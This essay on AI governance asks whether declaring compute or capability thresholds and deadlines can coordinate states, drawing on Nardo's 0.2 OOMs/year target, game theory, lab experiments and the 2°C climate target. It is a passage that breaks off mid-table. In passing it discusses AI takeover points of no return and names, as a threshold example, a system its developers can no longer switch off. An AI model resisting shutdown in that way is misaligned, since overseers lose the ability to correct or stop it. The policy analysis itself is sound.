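# Can declaring a threshold or deadline for AI capabilities bring about coordinated global action?

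## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Governments, scientists, companies and campaigners have begun to set thresholds and dates for artificial intelligence (AI). Some name an ability that no system should have without safeguards, or an amount of computing power above which nobody should train one. Others name the year in which they expect human-level AI, or the year by which they want states to have agreed what to do about it. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some of this is ordinary drafting, since a rule has to state where it applies. But a number of advocates argue that announcing a threshold or date would itself push governments to act together, even before anyone has settled on a law or a treaty.

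Proponents take climate policy as their model. Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argued that the goal of holding global warming below 2°C helped countries, organisations and individuals to coordinate by giving them something clear to measure, a shared picture of success, and common knowledge, meaning that each party knew what the others were aiming at and knew that the others knew this too. Nardo asserts this history without demonstrating it, and concludes that AI needs an equivalent.

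### The 0.2 OOMs/year proposal

Nardo proposed that humanity hold the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year until 2050. Since 10^0.2 is about 1.58, the largest permitted run could grow by about 58% a year, doubling every 18 months. In 2023 the rate was about 0.5 OOMs a year, which is roughly a tripling. Growth that would take ten years at that pace would take twenty-five under the target.

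Nardo needed a starting point to turn a growth rate into a ceiling, and chose 10^24 operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) for 2022. The ceiling for any year Y is then 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)), which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 for 2026. Nardo chose a past year because anyone who wanted a laxer limit would gain by stalling if the ceiling started from the industry's level on the day of the negotiation.

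*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* appeared two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Nardo estimated that training GPT-4 had taken 2.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eighteen times the target's ceiling for 2023. Under the target, GPT-4 would have had to wait until March 2029. One commenter objected that every developer without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status for six years. Nardo answered that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though some states kept their weapons. The commenter replied that those states had the power to enforce the arrangement, but OpenAI did not. Another commenter worried about an overhang: if chips kept improving while training runs stayed small, somebody could exceed the limit and leap far ahead.

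Nardo's general reply to objections about enforcement was that the post offered a target, not a policy, and that a target has "inherent coordination benefits". That second point is the claim in its simplest form. Nardo deliberately gave the number without a policy or a justification, so that people who disagreed about both could still agree on the number.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. According to a May 2025 Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he expects that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety regimes. This claim is much more ambitious than Nardo's, in which the target is only a first step. A number that helps willing governments settle on the same plan may do nothing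 to persuade a government that prefers to race, so evidence that a declaration did the first should not count as evidence that it can do the second.

### Four kinds of declaration

Much of the argument about lines and dates goes wrong because people use one word for different things.

A forecaster who writes that human-level AI will probably exist by 2035 has given a forecast date. This is a belief about what will happen, so nobody can comply with it or breach it.

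An action deadline is set for someone to meet. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as Arab News reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* that at the same summit he announced a call for states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, which governments could satisfy with a single meeting.

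A threshold, unlike a deadline, is a level with no date attached. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds as points, defined in advance, above which people consider more mitigations necessary. A capability threshold concerns what a system can do, for instance whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A compute threshold concerns how much computation went into training the system. It serves as a stand-in for capability because training compute tracks performance, with occasional surprising leaps, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains. Compute has the advantage of being a plain quantity, but the Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), regards capability as the better proxy for risk, and as easier to measure than risk itself.

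A threshold can coordinate only people who agree on it, and so far its advocates propose different numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring from 10^22 (*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*). Nardo's ceiling for 2026 is more than six times MIRI's limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge that would set the ban at 2.5 × 10^25, twenty-five times MIRI's limit.

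Both kinds of threshold also differ from red lines, which declare a use or behaviour unacceptable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 national prohibitions that address a use of AI and only 24 that address a capability.

A trigger is a threshold to which specified parties have tied a specified action in advance. The OECD lists what should happen when a system crosses a threshold as an open question, and until that is answered, a threshold is not a trigger. The best-known AI trigger was a clause in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces its history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform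 people at most economically valuable work, which is hard to apply in a contract worth billions. In December 2024 the press reported that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete definition, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. They changed the procedure in October 2025, and in April 2026 they announced terms under which payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the clause. The trigger never fired, but its history shows that the parties to a trigger can redefine it or drop it as the moment of decision approaches.

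### Arrival date and last useful date

Suppose that everyone accepted the same forecast date for human-level AI. Governments would still not know by when they had to act.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that planning should focus on the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to do so. This could come years before any obvious milestone. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow down. In another, a dangerous system is still contained, but rivals are about to build their own and there is no time left to persuade them. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that people should focus on the time when they can still act rather than the time of the event.

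A commenter objected that no such date exists except relative to some means of intervening. The commenter gave the example of a falling ball, which gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed each second. If the only net available can stop the ball at up to 19.6 metres per second, it must catch the ball within two seconds, but a net that can handle twice that speed has four. Kokotajlo agreed and pointed out that he had defined the date relative to a particular group with a particular amount of influence. The commenter still doubted that influence over AI would run out at an identifiable moment rather than gradually over decades.

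The objection seems right, and it makes the distinction more useful. Each measure has its own last useful starting date. In an invented example, a treaty needs four years to negotiate, ratify and put into force, and a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2040. Governments that begin in 2036 have a 50% chance of being ready in time. For a 90% chance, they must begin by 2028. An emergency order to shut down a data centre takes far less time to prepare, so work on it can begin much later. If Kokotajlo is right that commercial interests can close off political options before the technology arrives, even 2028 is too late for the treaty. So a scientist who announces "2040" to create urgency may leave ministers thinking they have well over a decade to act.

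### From attention to changed conduct

Several steps separate a declaration from a safer world. People have to notice it, and officials have to put the subject on the agenda of a body that can act on it. States then have to hold talks and make commitments, and governments or companies have to change their behavior. Success at one step does not show success at the next, and some efforts to govern AI have already stopped partway.

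Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, have drawn attention and led to talks. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that scores of countries ended a conference in Geneva that November by agreeing to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Tegmark complained that states had declared it enough to talk about the issue for a fourteenth year.

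The UN Security Council, one of the highest international forums, took up AI in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, asked it for international safety standards. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Commitments can also stall. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. A company can publish a policy without following it, and vague wording makes this hard to detect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds in this area remain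 largely qualitative.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The claim can be true only if the relevant governments or companies changed what they were doing after the declaration, but that change alone does not prove it. Each case also needs evidence on whether they would have changed anyway, and whether their own documents, such as laws, budgets, negotiating records and internal plans, cite the threshold or deadline.

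The middle question is the hardest to answer, because other causes are usually present. An accident may have frightened governments into acting. The safer course may have become cheaper. A powerful state may have pressed the others, or states may already have shared the same interests, so that the declaration only recorded what each intended to do. Guterres's deadline is an example. The Barbados summit followed cyberattacks, technological outages and public expressions of alarm from some of the leading developers. If states do produce a framework by the end of 2027, the deadline may have helped cause it, but so may the cyberattacks.

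Nardo's target shows how a declared goal could be met without having had any effect. A commenter observed that AI computing can outgrow total computing only while its share of the total is rising. Once that share levels off, AI training can grow no faster than the supply of chips. If the supply doubles every two years, it grows by about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, which is below Nardo's growth limit. Developers would then stay within the limit because of the chip supply, but an observer who looked only at the trend might credit the target.

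Documents can help show whether a declared threshold or deadline led governments to act, but they are not decisive. Officials can cite a popular target to justify a decision they had already made, and they can respond to a target without mentioning it. The most persuasive record would show them working backwards from the threshold or deadline to a particular measure, and giving something up to adopt it. Comparisons also help. If states moved just as fast on a similar problem for which nobody had declared a threshold or deadline, the declaration probably had little effect. Because there are so few cases, and none is an experiment, the answer will usually be a matter of degree. Forgotten declarations also need to be counted along with famous ones, since a list of only successes would make any method look effective.

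### Who declares

Anyone can declare a threshold or deadline, but its effect depends a good deal on whose conduct the declarer controls and whether others have reason to believe the announcement.

Scientists such as Tegmark, and campaigners such as the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, can draw attention but cannot bind anyone. Employees of AI companies have inside knowledge, and 1,224 of them signed an open letter in 2026 warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The companies control what they train and release, but they have a financial interest in whether a threshold is declared. Until October 2025, as TechRadar explained, OpenAI alone could declare AGI under its contract with Microsoft, and it stood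 to gain by doing so. To address this, the revised agreement that OpenAI announced requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration.

A UN Secretary-General has a larger audience but no power to compel anyone to act. Guterres also set his one-year deadline about five weeks before leaving office, so his successor will have to remind governments of it. Heads of government can at least commit their own states. In September 2026, more than twenty of them, including the leaders of Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety testing and a possible UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). But Guterres himself says that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, and a declaration without them would not cover most of the conduct it is meant to change. The French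 president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested requiring companies to accept a set of AI security principles in order to access markets, which would be one way to influence them from outside.

States acting by treaty have the most authority because they can make a threshold binding, but they also find it hardest to declare one. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, for example, took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a threshold.

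## Why might a known threshold help states cooperate?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes helping willing governments to agree from winning over reluctant ones. It also describes fairly precisely when fear of a threshold can turn the second, harder problem into the first. Economists and psychologists have tested this theory in laboratory experiments with more than a thousand people, most of them students.

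### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. For example, ten states might each choose whether to develop a dangerous technology or hold back. A state that holds back loses 3 units but makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 unit to every state, including itself. If k states hold back, each of them ends up with k − 3, and each of the others with k.

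A state that switches from holding back to proceeding saves 3 and loses 1, so it gains 2 however many of the other nine hold back. All ten therefore proceed and get nothing, although each would have had 7 if all had held back. This can happen even when every state knows all the payoffs and wants the better outcome.

Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development has this structure, and that states will find it harder to escape than they did with nuclear or biological weapons because AI has both civilian and military uses, is hard to verify and is cheap to enter. The paper is preliminary and has a single author. Its main real-world test of the AI argument is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens to thousands of drones a month within two years. The behavior of two countries already at war is a poor guide to what governments at peace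 could agree on.

In a coordination game, each party wants to cooperate if enough others do. Drivers choosing a side of the road, for example, want to be on the same side as everyone else. Such a game has more than one equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Some equilibria can be much better than others, and the parties must expect the same thing of each other to reach a good one. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. The option only has to stand out, and a round number is often enough. A public declaration is an obvious way to make an option stand out.

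### Adding a threshold

Suppose now that every state knows a disaster will reduce each state's payoff by 15 unless at least eight of the ten hold back. If exactly eight hold back, each of them gets 8 − 3 = 5. Without the disaster, a state that stopped holding back would still gain 2, but stopping now triggers the disaster and leaves it with 7 − 15 = −8. So none of the eight wants to stop, and self-interest, which undermined cooperation before, now supports it without a treaty or inspectors.

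"All proceed" is also stable, however. If no state holds back, each gets −15, and a state that held back alone would get −17. Holding back makes sense for a state only if it expects seven others to do the same. If only six others do, it bears the burden of holding back and suffers the disaster anyway. A declaration could help here because all ten states already prefer the outcome in which eight hold back to the one in which none do, but they lack confidence in each other.

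However, the threshold secures only the minimum cooperation needed. The ten states would do best as a group if all of them held back, but once eight are doing so, a ninth has no reason to join. Declaring a threshold of eight also doesn't settle which eight states will hold back. The two that don't each get a payoff of 8, compared with 5 for the others, so every state would prefer to be one of the two. Negotiations could break down over this even though all ten fear the disaster. A threshold of ten would remove the dispute, but then any single state could cause the disaster by not holding back.

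### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Scientists can rarely name the exact point at which a danger begins. Suppose they know only that the threshold is equally likely to be any of w consecutive numbers. If w is 4 and the range runs from seven to ten, all ten states must hold back to be safe. If one leaves, the remaining nine are too few only if the threshold is ten, which has a one in four chance. Leaving therefore raises the state's expected loss by 15/4 = 3.75 and saves it only 2, so it stays.

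More generally, a state at the top of the range weighs a saving of 2 against an expected loss of 15/w. Cooperation holds at w = 7, where the expected loss is about 2.14, but fails at w = 8, where it is about 1.88.

Cooperation collapses completely if, for example, the threshold could lie anywhere from three to ten, which makes w = 8. The first state to leave adds a one in eight chance of disaster for all ten states, but it comes out about an eighth of a unit ahead. The same is true of each state that follows, until eight have left and disaster is certain. The last two then leave because they have nothing left to protect. Every state ends up with −15 when it could have had 7.

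The example assumes that states care about average results and don't especially fear the worst case. It also depends on how bad the disaster is. If the loss were 150 instead of 15, ten states would cooperate however vague the threshold. Some of the people who warn about AI have human extinction in mind, and a government that fully believed them would hold back even with a very rough idea of where the danger begins. But a government that gave the warning only a one in ten chance of being right would put the expected loss at 15 again, and would hold back only if the range were seven or less.

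### When the line is also a finish line

So far, a state that proceeds has gained only the 2 it saves by not holding back. AI developers and their governments expect to gain far more than that, which the model can represent as a prize, P, for any state that proceeds. When the threshold is known and exactly eight states are holding back, one that then proceeds gains 2 + P and loses 15. Once P exceeds 13, it does better by proceeding, so knowing exactly where the threshold lies no longer helps. At P = 14, for instance, it would have 7 − 15 + 14 = 6, against 5 for holding back.

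A smaller prize also hurts cooperation, because less uncertainty is then enough to break it down. A state at the top of the range stays only if 15/w is at least 2 + P.

| Prize for proceeding (P) | Widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 13 | 1 (the threshold must be known exactly) |
| Above 13 | None |

A threshold becomes a target when the same thing that makes crossing it dangerous also makes it valuable. Countries profit from burning fuel, but they gain nothing from being the first to reach 2°C of warming. An AI system that could break into almost any computer network, or do AI research without human help, is listed as a danger because of its power, and governments and companies want it for the same reason. A precise public description of such a system could help a rival decide what to build. Declaring a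 threshold that describes a failure, such as a system that its developers can no longer switch off, is less likely to start a race because there is much less to gain from reaching it.

Sometimes a state proceeds only because it expects a rival to cross the threshold first and dominate it, so the prize, P, is avoiding defeat. This part of P shrinks if the state can see that its rivals are holding back, so inspections could reduce P enough for cooperation to hold. Inspections do less to reduce the expected gains in profit or military advantage. Those gains may even grow when others hold back, because the state that proceeds would face no competition.

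The race argument also has a weakness. Taken literally, the example has a state accept a disaster for a prize that barely outweighs it, and no prize could outweigh extinction. A state that races must therefore doubt the warning or believe that it can manage the danger. Moderate doubt is enough. If a government thinks the warning has an even chance of being wrong, its expected loss is 7.5, and a prize of 6 is then enough to tempt it. So a declaration backed by good evidence might slow a race, while one that describes the prize well but the danger badly might speed it up.

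Dates can work in the same way. A forecast date for human-level AI can help governments plan to restrain it, but can also help them plan to build it first.

### Known and unknown thresholds in the laboratory

Many later experiments build on a game introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players received €40 each, and over ten rounds each could put €0, €2 or €4 a round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. Most groups missed the target. Even at 90%, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the 90% version.

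Expected payoffs explain much of the failure at lower risks. A player who gives an equal share pays €20 and keeps €20. A player who gives nothing, in a group that fails, can expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. At 50%, meeting the target was worth no more on average than gambling, and at 10% it was worth less. At 90%, cooperation was plainly the better choice and everybody knew the threshold, but the players could not discuss a plan, and about half of the groups still failed.

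In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate a little. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of a game. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. Even a cheap chip therefore cost its buyer more than it returned, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma without a threshold. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding.

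When the players knew both the threshold and the loss, which was €15, eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When only the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When only the threshold was uncertain, anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the disaster, and the tenth had a 7% chance. When both were uncertain, seven groups had no chance and the best of the other three had a 20% chance.

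Players facing an uncertain threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips, compared with 152 among players who knew the threshold and the loss, and they also pledged slightly more. But they bought about half as many chips, 77 per group compared with 151, so the announcements were a misleading guide to which groups would do better. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while 82% of those who didn't know it bought fewer.

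The second version suggests that states can disagree about how bad a danger is, so long as they agree on where it begins and that it is worth avoiding. Players had no reason to doubt that the disaster was worth avoiding, because if the others gave 15 chips each, a player could save at most €5.25 by giving nothing, while the disaster would cost at least €10. In Milinski and colleagues' game, the disaster might not happen even if the group fell short, and groups did worse as it became less likely. Governments that disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all are closer to that situation.

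### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

In the example of the ten states, cooperation breaks down between w = 7 and w = 8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a similar dividing line for their chip game and tested it. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but loses a €0.05 return, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of R chips, withholding one chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Cooperation should therefore hold as long as 15/R is at least 0.95, which means a range of up to about 15.8 chips. Ten groups of ten students played each version.

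| Possible thresholds (chips) | Predicted outcome | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Cooperation | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Cooperation | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the 145 to 155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the disaster. When the range doubled to 140 to 160, every group suffered it. This strongly supports the theory, which predicted before anyone played where cooperation would break down. But the results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so exactly that they appear to come from the same sessions. If so, only the three middle rows are new evidence.

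*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) includes the same two sets of results and adds a version with no threshold. Groups bought an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain threshold, and 151 with a known one. The uncertain threshold therefore raised effort by more than half, which is useful if harm grows gradually. But the extra effort gave the groups almost no protection against the disaster, because no purchase below 100 chips could prevent it.

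Players in the chip game knew the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) withheld the odds from some players, a condition economists call ambiguity. They used the six-player game, with €40 for each player, and added non-binding proposals. A group that fell short of the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Ten groups played each of the five versions, for a total of 300 students.

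With a known threshold of €120, all ten groups succeeded, and seven of them reached exactly €120. In the other versions, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, in steps of €20, and participants drew a ball at the end to determine it. To compare the versions, the researchers counted how many groups reached €120. When players knew the odds, two groups in ten did, whether all the values were equally likely or the middle ones were more likely. When players did not know the odds, one group in ten did in one version and none did in the other. In the version where none did, a student in another room had decided how many balls to assign to each value, without knowing what the balls were for.

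€120 stood out in every version of the game because it was the middle of the range and the total a group would reach if everyone gave €2 a round. Players' proposals to one another averaged close to €120 throughout, yet most groups with an uncertain threshold still fell short of it. This result matters most for advocates of targets, because Nardo's "inherent coordination benefits" would have to come from this kind of agreement on a number.

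When players knew the odds, groups that proposed more also tended to give more, so the proposals had some value. When players did not know the odds, the first proposals bore no clear relation to what followed, and players took their cue from the opening round. In the version where the student had placed the balls, the group with the lowest total gave €6 in the first round and €26 in the whole game, while the group with the highest total started with €14 and reached €118. If states behave similarly, early restraint by a few large states may do more than a number that all of them endorse.

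Uncertainty does not always do so much harm. Dannenberg and colleagues cite theoretical work in which uncertainty raises contributions when the shared benefit is valuable enough, and an experiment in which moderate uncertainty helped. Results are also mixed for ambiguity, where people don't know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some studies find groups do worse under ambiguity, while others find no significant difference.

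### Warnings that arrive late, and deadlines

Governments may learn more about a danger as they get closer to it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether such information can help a group that did not know the threshold at the start. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and gave each $40 to play a ten-round game. Ten groups of six played each of four versions. One version had a known threshold of $120. In the other three, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and others that it had narrowed to between $108 and $132.

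Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance on average of avoiding the disaster, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. The wide warning did not help, as groups that received it had a 38% chance. The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Groups that received it had a 61% chance, but the improvement over 42% was not statistically significant, and Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that ten groups per version were probably too few to establish it. Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten collected the $132 that would have made them completely safe. A fair share of that sum was $22 a player, $2 more than a fair share of $120.

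Uncertainty seems less harmful in the Australian game than in the chip game, where it reduced the chance of success almost to nothing. Hurlstone and colleagues point to the Australian game's ten rounds, which let players respond to what others had done. Part of the difference probably also comes from where the range of possible thresholds began. In the Australian game it began at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk a little. In the chip game it began higher, and a group that contributed 77 chips was no safer than one that contributed none.

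These experiments do not yield a general rule for how precise a threshold must be. In the chip game, the range that worked extended about 3% on either side of its middle value, while the narrow warning in Australia extended 10%. According to theory, the limit on imprecision depends on the size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it, so a percentage from either laboratory would mean little for climate change or AI.

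A date raises a different problem, because a group that knows how long it has may wait. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) cites theoretical models in which players put off contributing when they know when disaster will strike. Its experiment compared groups of six who knew the game would last ten rounds with groups whose game ended by dice roll, after ten rounds on average. Not knowing the end encouraged players to repay one another's contributions, but it also polarized the results. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) concludes from work of this kind that uncertainty about timing helps in certain cases, while uncertainty about the threshold generally hurts.

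A known date for the danger may do less for cooperation than a known threshold, but there is some evidence that deadlines for intermediate steps help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which groups had to reach a first target by the middle of the game. Contributions rose as that deadline approached, dropped sharply, then rose again, and the groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target.

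### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg designed their game with climate negotiations in mind. Governments had named 2°C as a limit in 2009, but three years later the two economists wrote that identifying a threshold "seems not to have helped the negotiations much at all." They attributed this to uncertainty about the real danger point, which led governments to behave like the students who had proposed high targets and then bought few chips.

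A declaration may still lead governments that had not taken the danger seriously to count the loss of 15. It may also give those that already fear the danger but distrust each other enough confidence to be one of the eight. A public number also makes breaches easier to see, which matters because states deal with each other repeatedly. Dasdan cites a standard game theory result that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the players are patient, expect to keep meeting and can observe what the others do, but doubts that AI development meets these conditions.

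But declaring a number does not reveal where the danger is. If the evidence puts the threshold anywhere from three to ten, a summit that declares it to be eight has not narrowed the range, and a government that understands the evidence has as much reason to leave as before. Governments could mistake the declared number for the true one and cooperate, but they would then stop at eight and suffer the disaster if the real threshold were nine or ten.

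Research might narrow the range in which a threshold could lie, which a declaration cannot do. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' computer model, players can pay to learn the threshold. Groups are more successful when this information is cheap and less successful when it is expensive. Learning the threshold is never worth more to an individual player than the cost of cooperating, so players acting alone will pay for it only when it costs much less than that. When buyers share what they learn, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk. False information does serious damage, particularly when it comes from well-connected sources. Fernández Domingos and colleagues name AI as one problem of this general kind, but the model's players follow a few fixed strategies and are very different from governments. The model's most useful suggestion for AI policy is that states might do better to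 pay jointly for measurement than to wait for each to do its own.

Almost all of the evidence comes from students, who are an imperfect substitute for states. Of the 20 related studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list, 19 used students. Results from other people are somewhat reassuring. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 Colombian fishers play a game about shared resources, and those who faced thresholds remained cooperative on average. But unlike a fisher, who decides alone, a minister has to answer to a parliament and to industries that would lose money.

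States are also unequal, whereas the players in the games described so far all started with the same sum. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment from 2011 in which software made three players in each group give the maximum for three rounds and the other three give nothing. Once players could choose, those who had kept their money still gave much less than the others. Groups that could exchange pledges were far more likely to avoid the disaster, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference.

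Milinski told IPS News that cooperation falls as groups get larger, and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game. Group size may be less of an obstacle for AI, if Guterres is right that two countries and a limited number of companies hold the most dangerous capabilities. A bigger problem is that no player in any of these experiments could win anything by crossing the threshold. The experiments tested the example with P at zero, but the race argument applies when P is large.

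Barrett and Dannenberg advise states to stop relying on fear of the danger and to supply a penalty themselves, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of an agreement. In the example, if the states that hold back can impose a penalty of more than 2 on any state that proceeds, holding back is the better choice however vague the danger is. With a prize, the penalty has to exceed 2 + P. States can also decide where the penalty begins, so they can know that line exactly even when the danger remains uncertain. For this to work, they must be able to detect a crossing, and enough of them must be willing to penalize a state that may be the most powerful among them.

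## What did the 2°C and 1.5°C targets change?

Nardo modelled the proposed AI target on the 2°C limit for global warming, but did not show that the limit had worked. Climate policy is a good place to check whether such targets work, because nearly every government accepted the 2°C limit, scientists have measured progress against it for years, and the world is now about to pass the stricter 1.5°C limit that governments added later.

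### How "dangerous" became a number

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not define "dangerous". The economist William Nordhaus had suggested 2°C as a rough limit in the 1970s, because further warming would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. European Union ministers endorsed the figure in 1996. World leaders included it in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a political declaration. A year later, at Cancún, governments made it a formal goal and promised to review whether 1.5°C would be better.

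*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Reto Knutti and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that no scientific assessment had shown 2°C to be safe. Scientists can estimate what happens to coral reefs or harvests at each level of warming, but how much loss to accept is a political question. The figure probably appealed partly because it is a round number. A summit seems less likely to have agreed on 3.6 degrees, the same limit in Fahrenheit.

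Negotiators in Paris added the 1.5°C target in 2015 to win the support of small island states, according to the energy analyst Michael Liebreich in *The Pragmatic Climate Reset*. The 195 countries agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Ganti, Fuss and colleagues (2026) note in *Exceeding 1.5 °C requires rethinking accountability in climate policy* that it was unclear how the two targets related to each other. The vagueness made agreement easier, since governments content with 2°C could sign alongside those that needed 1.5°C. It also left unclear which target governments would be accountable for meeting.

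### From a temperature to a date

No government controls the world's temperature, so a limit on warming does not specify what any of them should do. Scientists can convert it into a limit on future emissions, called a carbon budget, because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. At current rates, five years of emissions add about 200 billion tonnes and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

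In a 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of that year and keep an even chance of staying within the limit. For a two in three chance, the carbon budget was 420 billion tonnes. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year, a rate that would exhaust the larger budget in about 14 years and the smaller one in ten. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half that rate and each budget would last twice as long. They would have to reach zero by about 2045 to stay within the larger budget, or by about 2038 to stay within the smaller one.

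The IPCC's own pathways were more detailed, and some allowed the temperature to exceed the target slightly and temporarily. In these pathways, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reached net zero, where people remove as much as they emit, around 2050. This turned the temperature target into two dates, but the dates depended on how large a risk of missing the target to accept, which is again a political choice.

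### Warming projections before and after Paris

The 2°C and 1.5°C targets gave governments a benchmark for measuring their collective shortfall. UNEP's Emissions Gap Report compares the path that emissions are on with the path that would meet the target. UNEP published the first edition in 2010, the year after Copenhagen, to assess whether countries' new pledges were enough for 2°C or 1.5°C.

The targets' effect on emissions is harder to determine. Before the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected warming of 3 to 3.5°C this century, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. The latest editions of UNEP's report give lower figures.

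| Edition | Warming if current policies continue | Warming if countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
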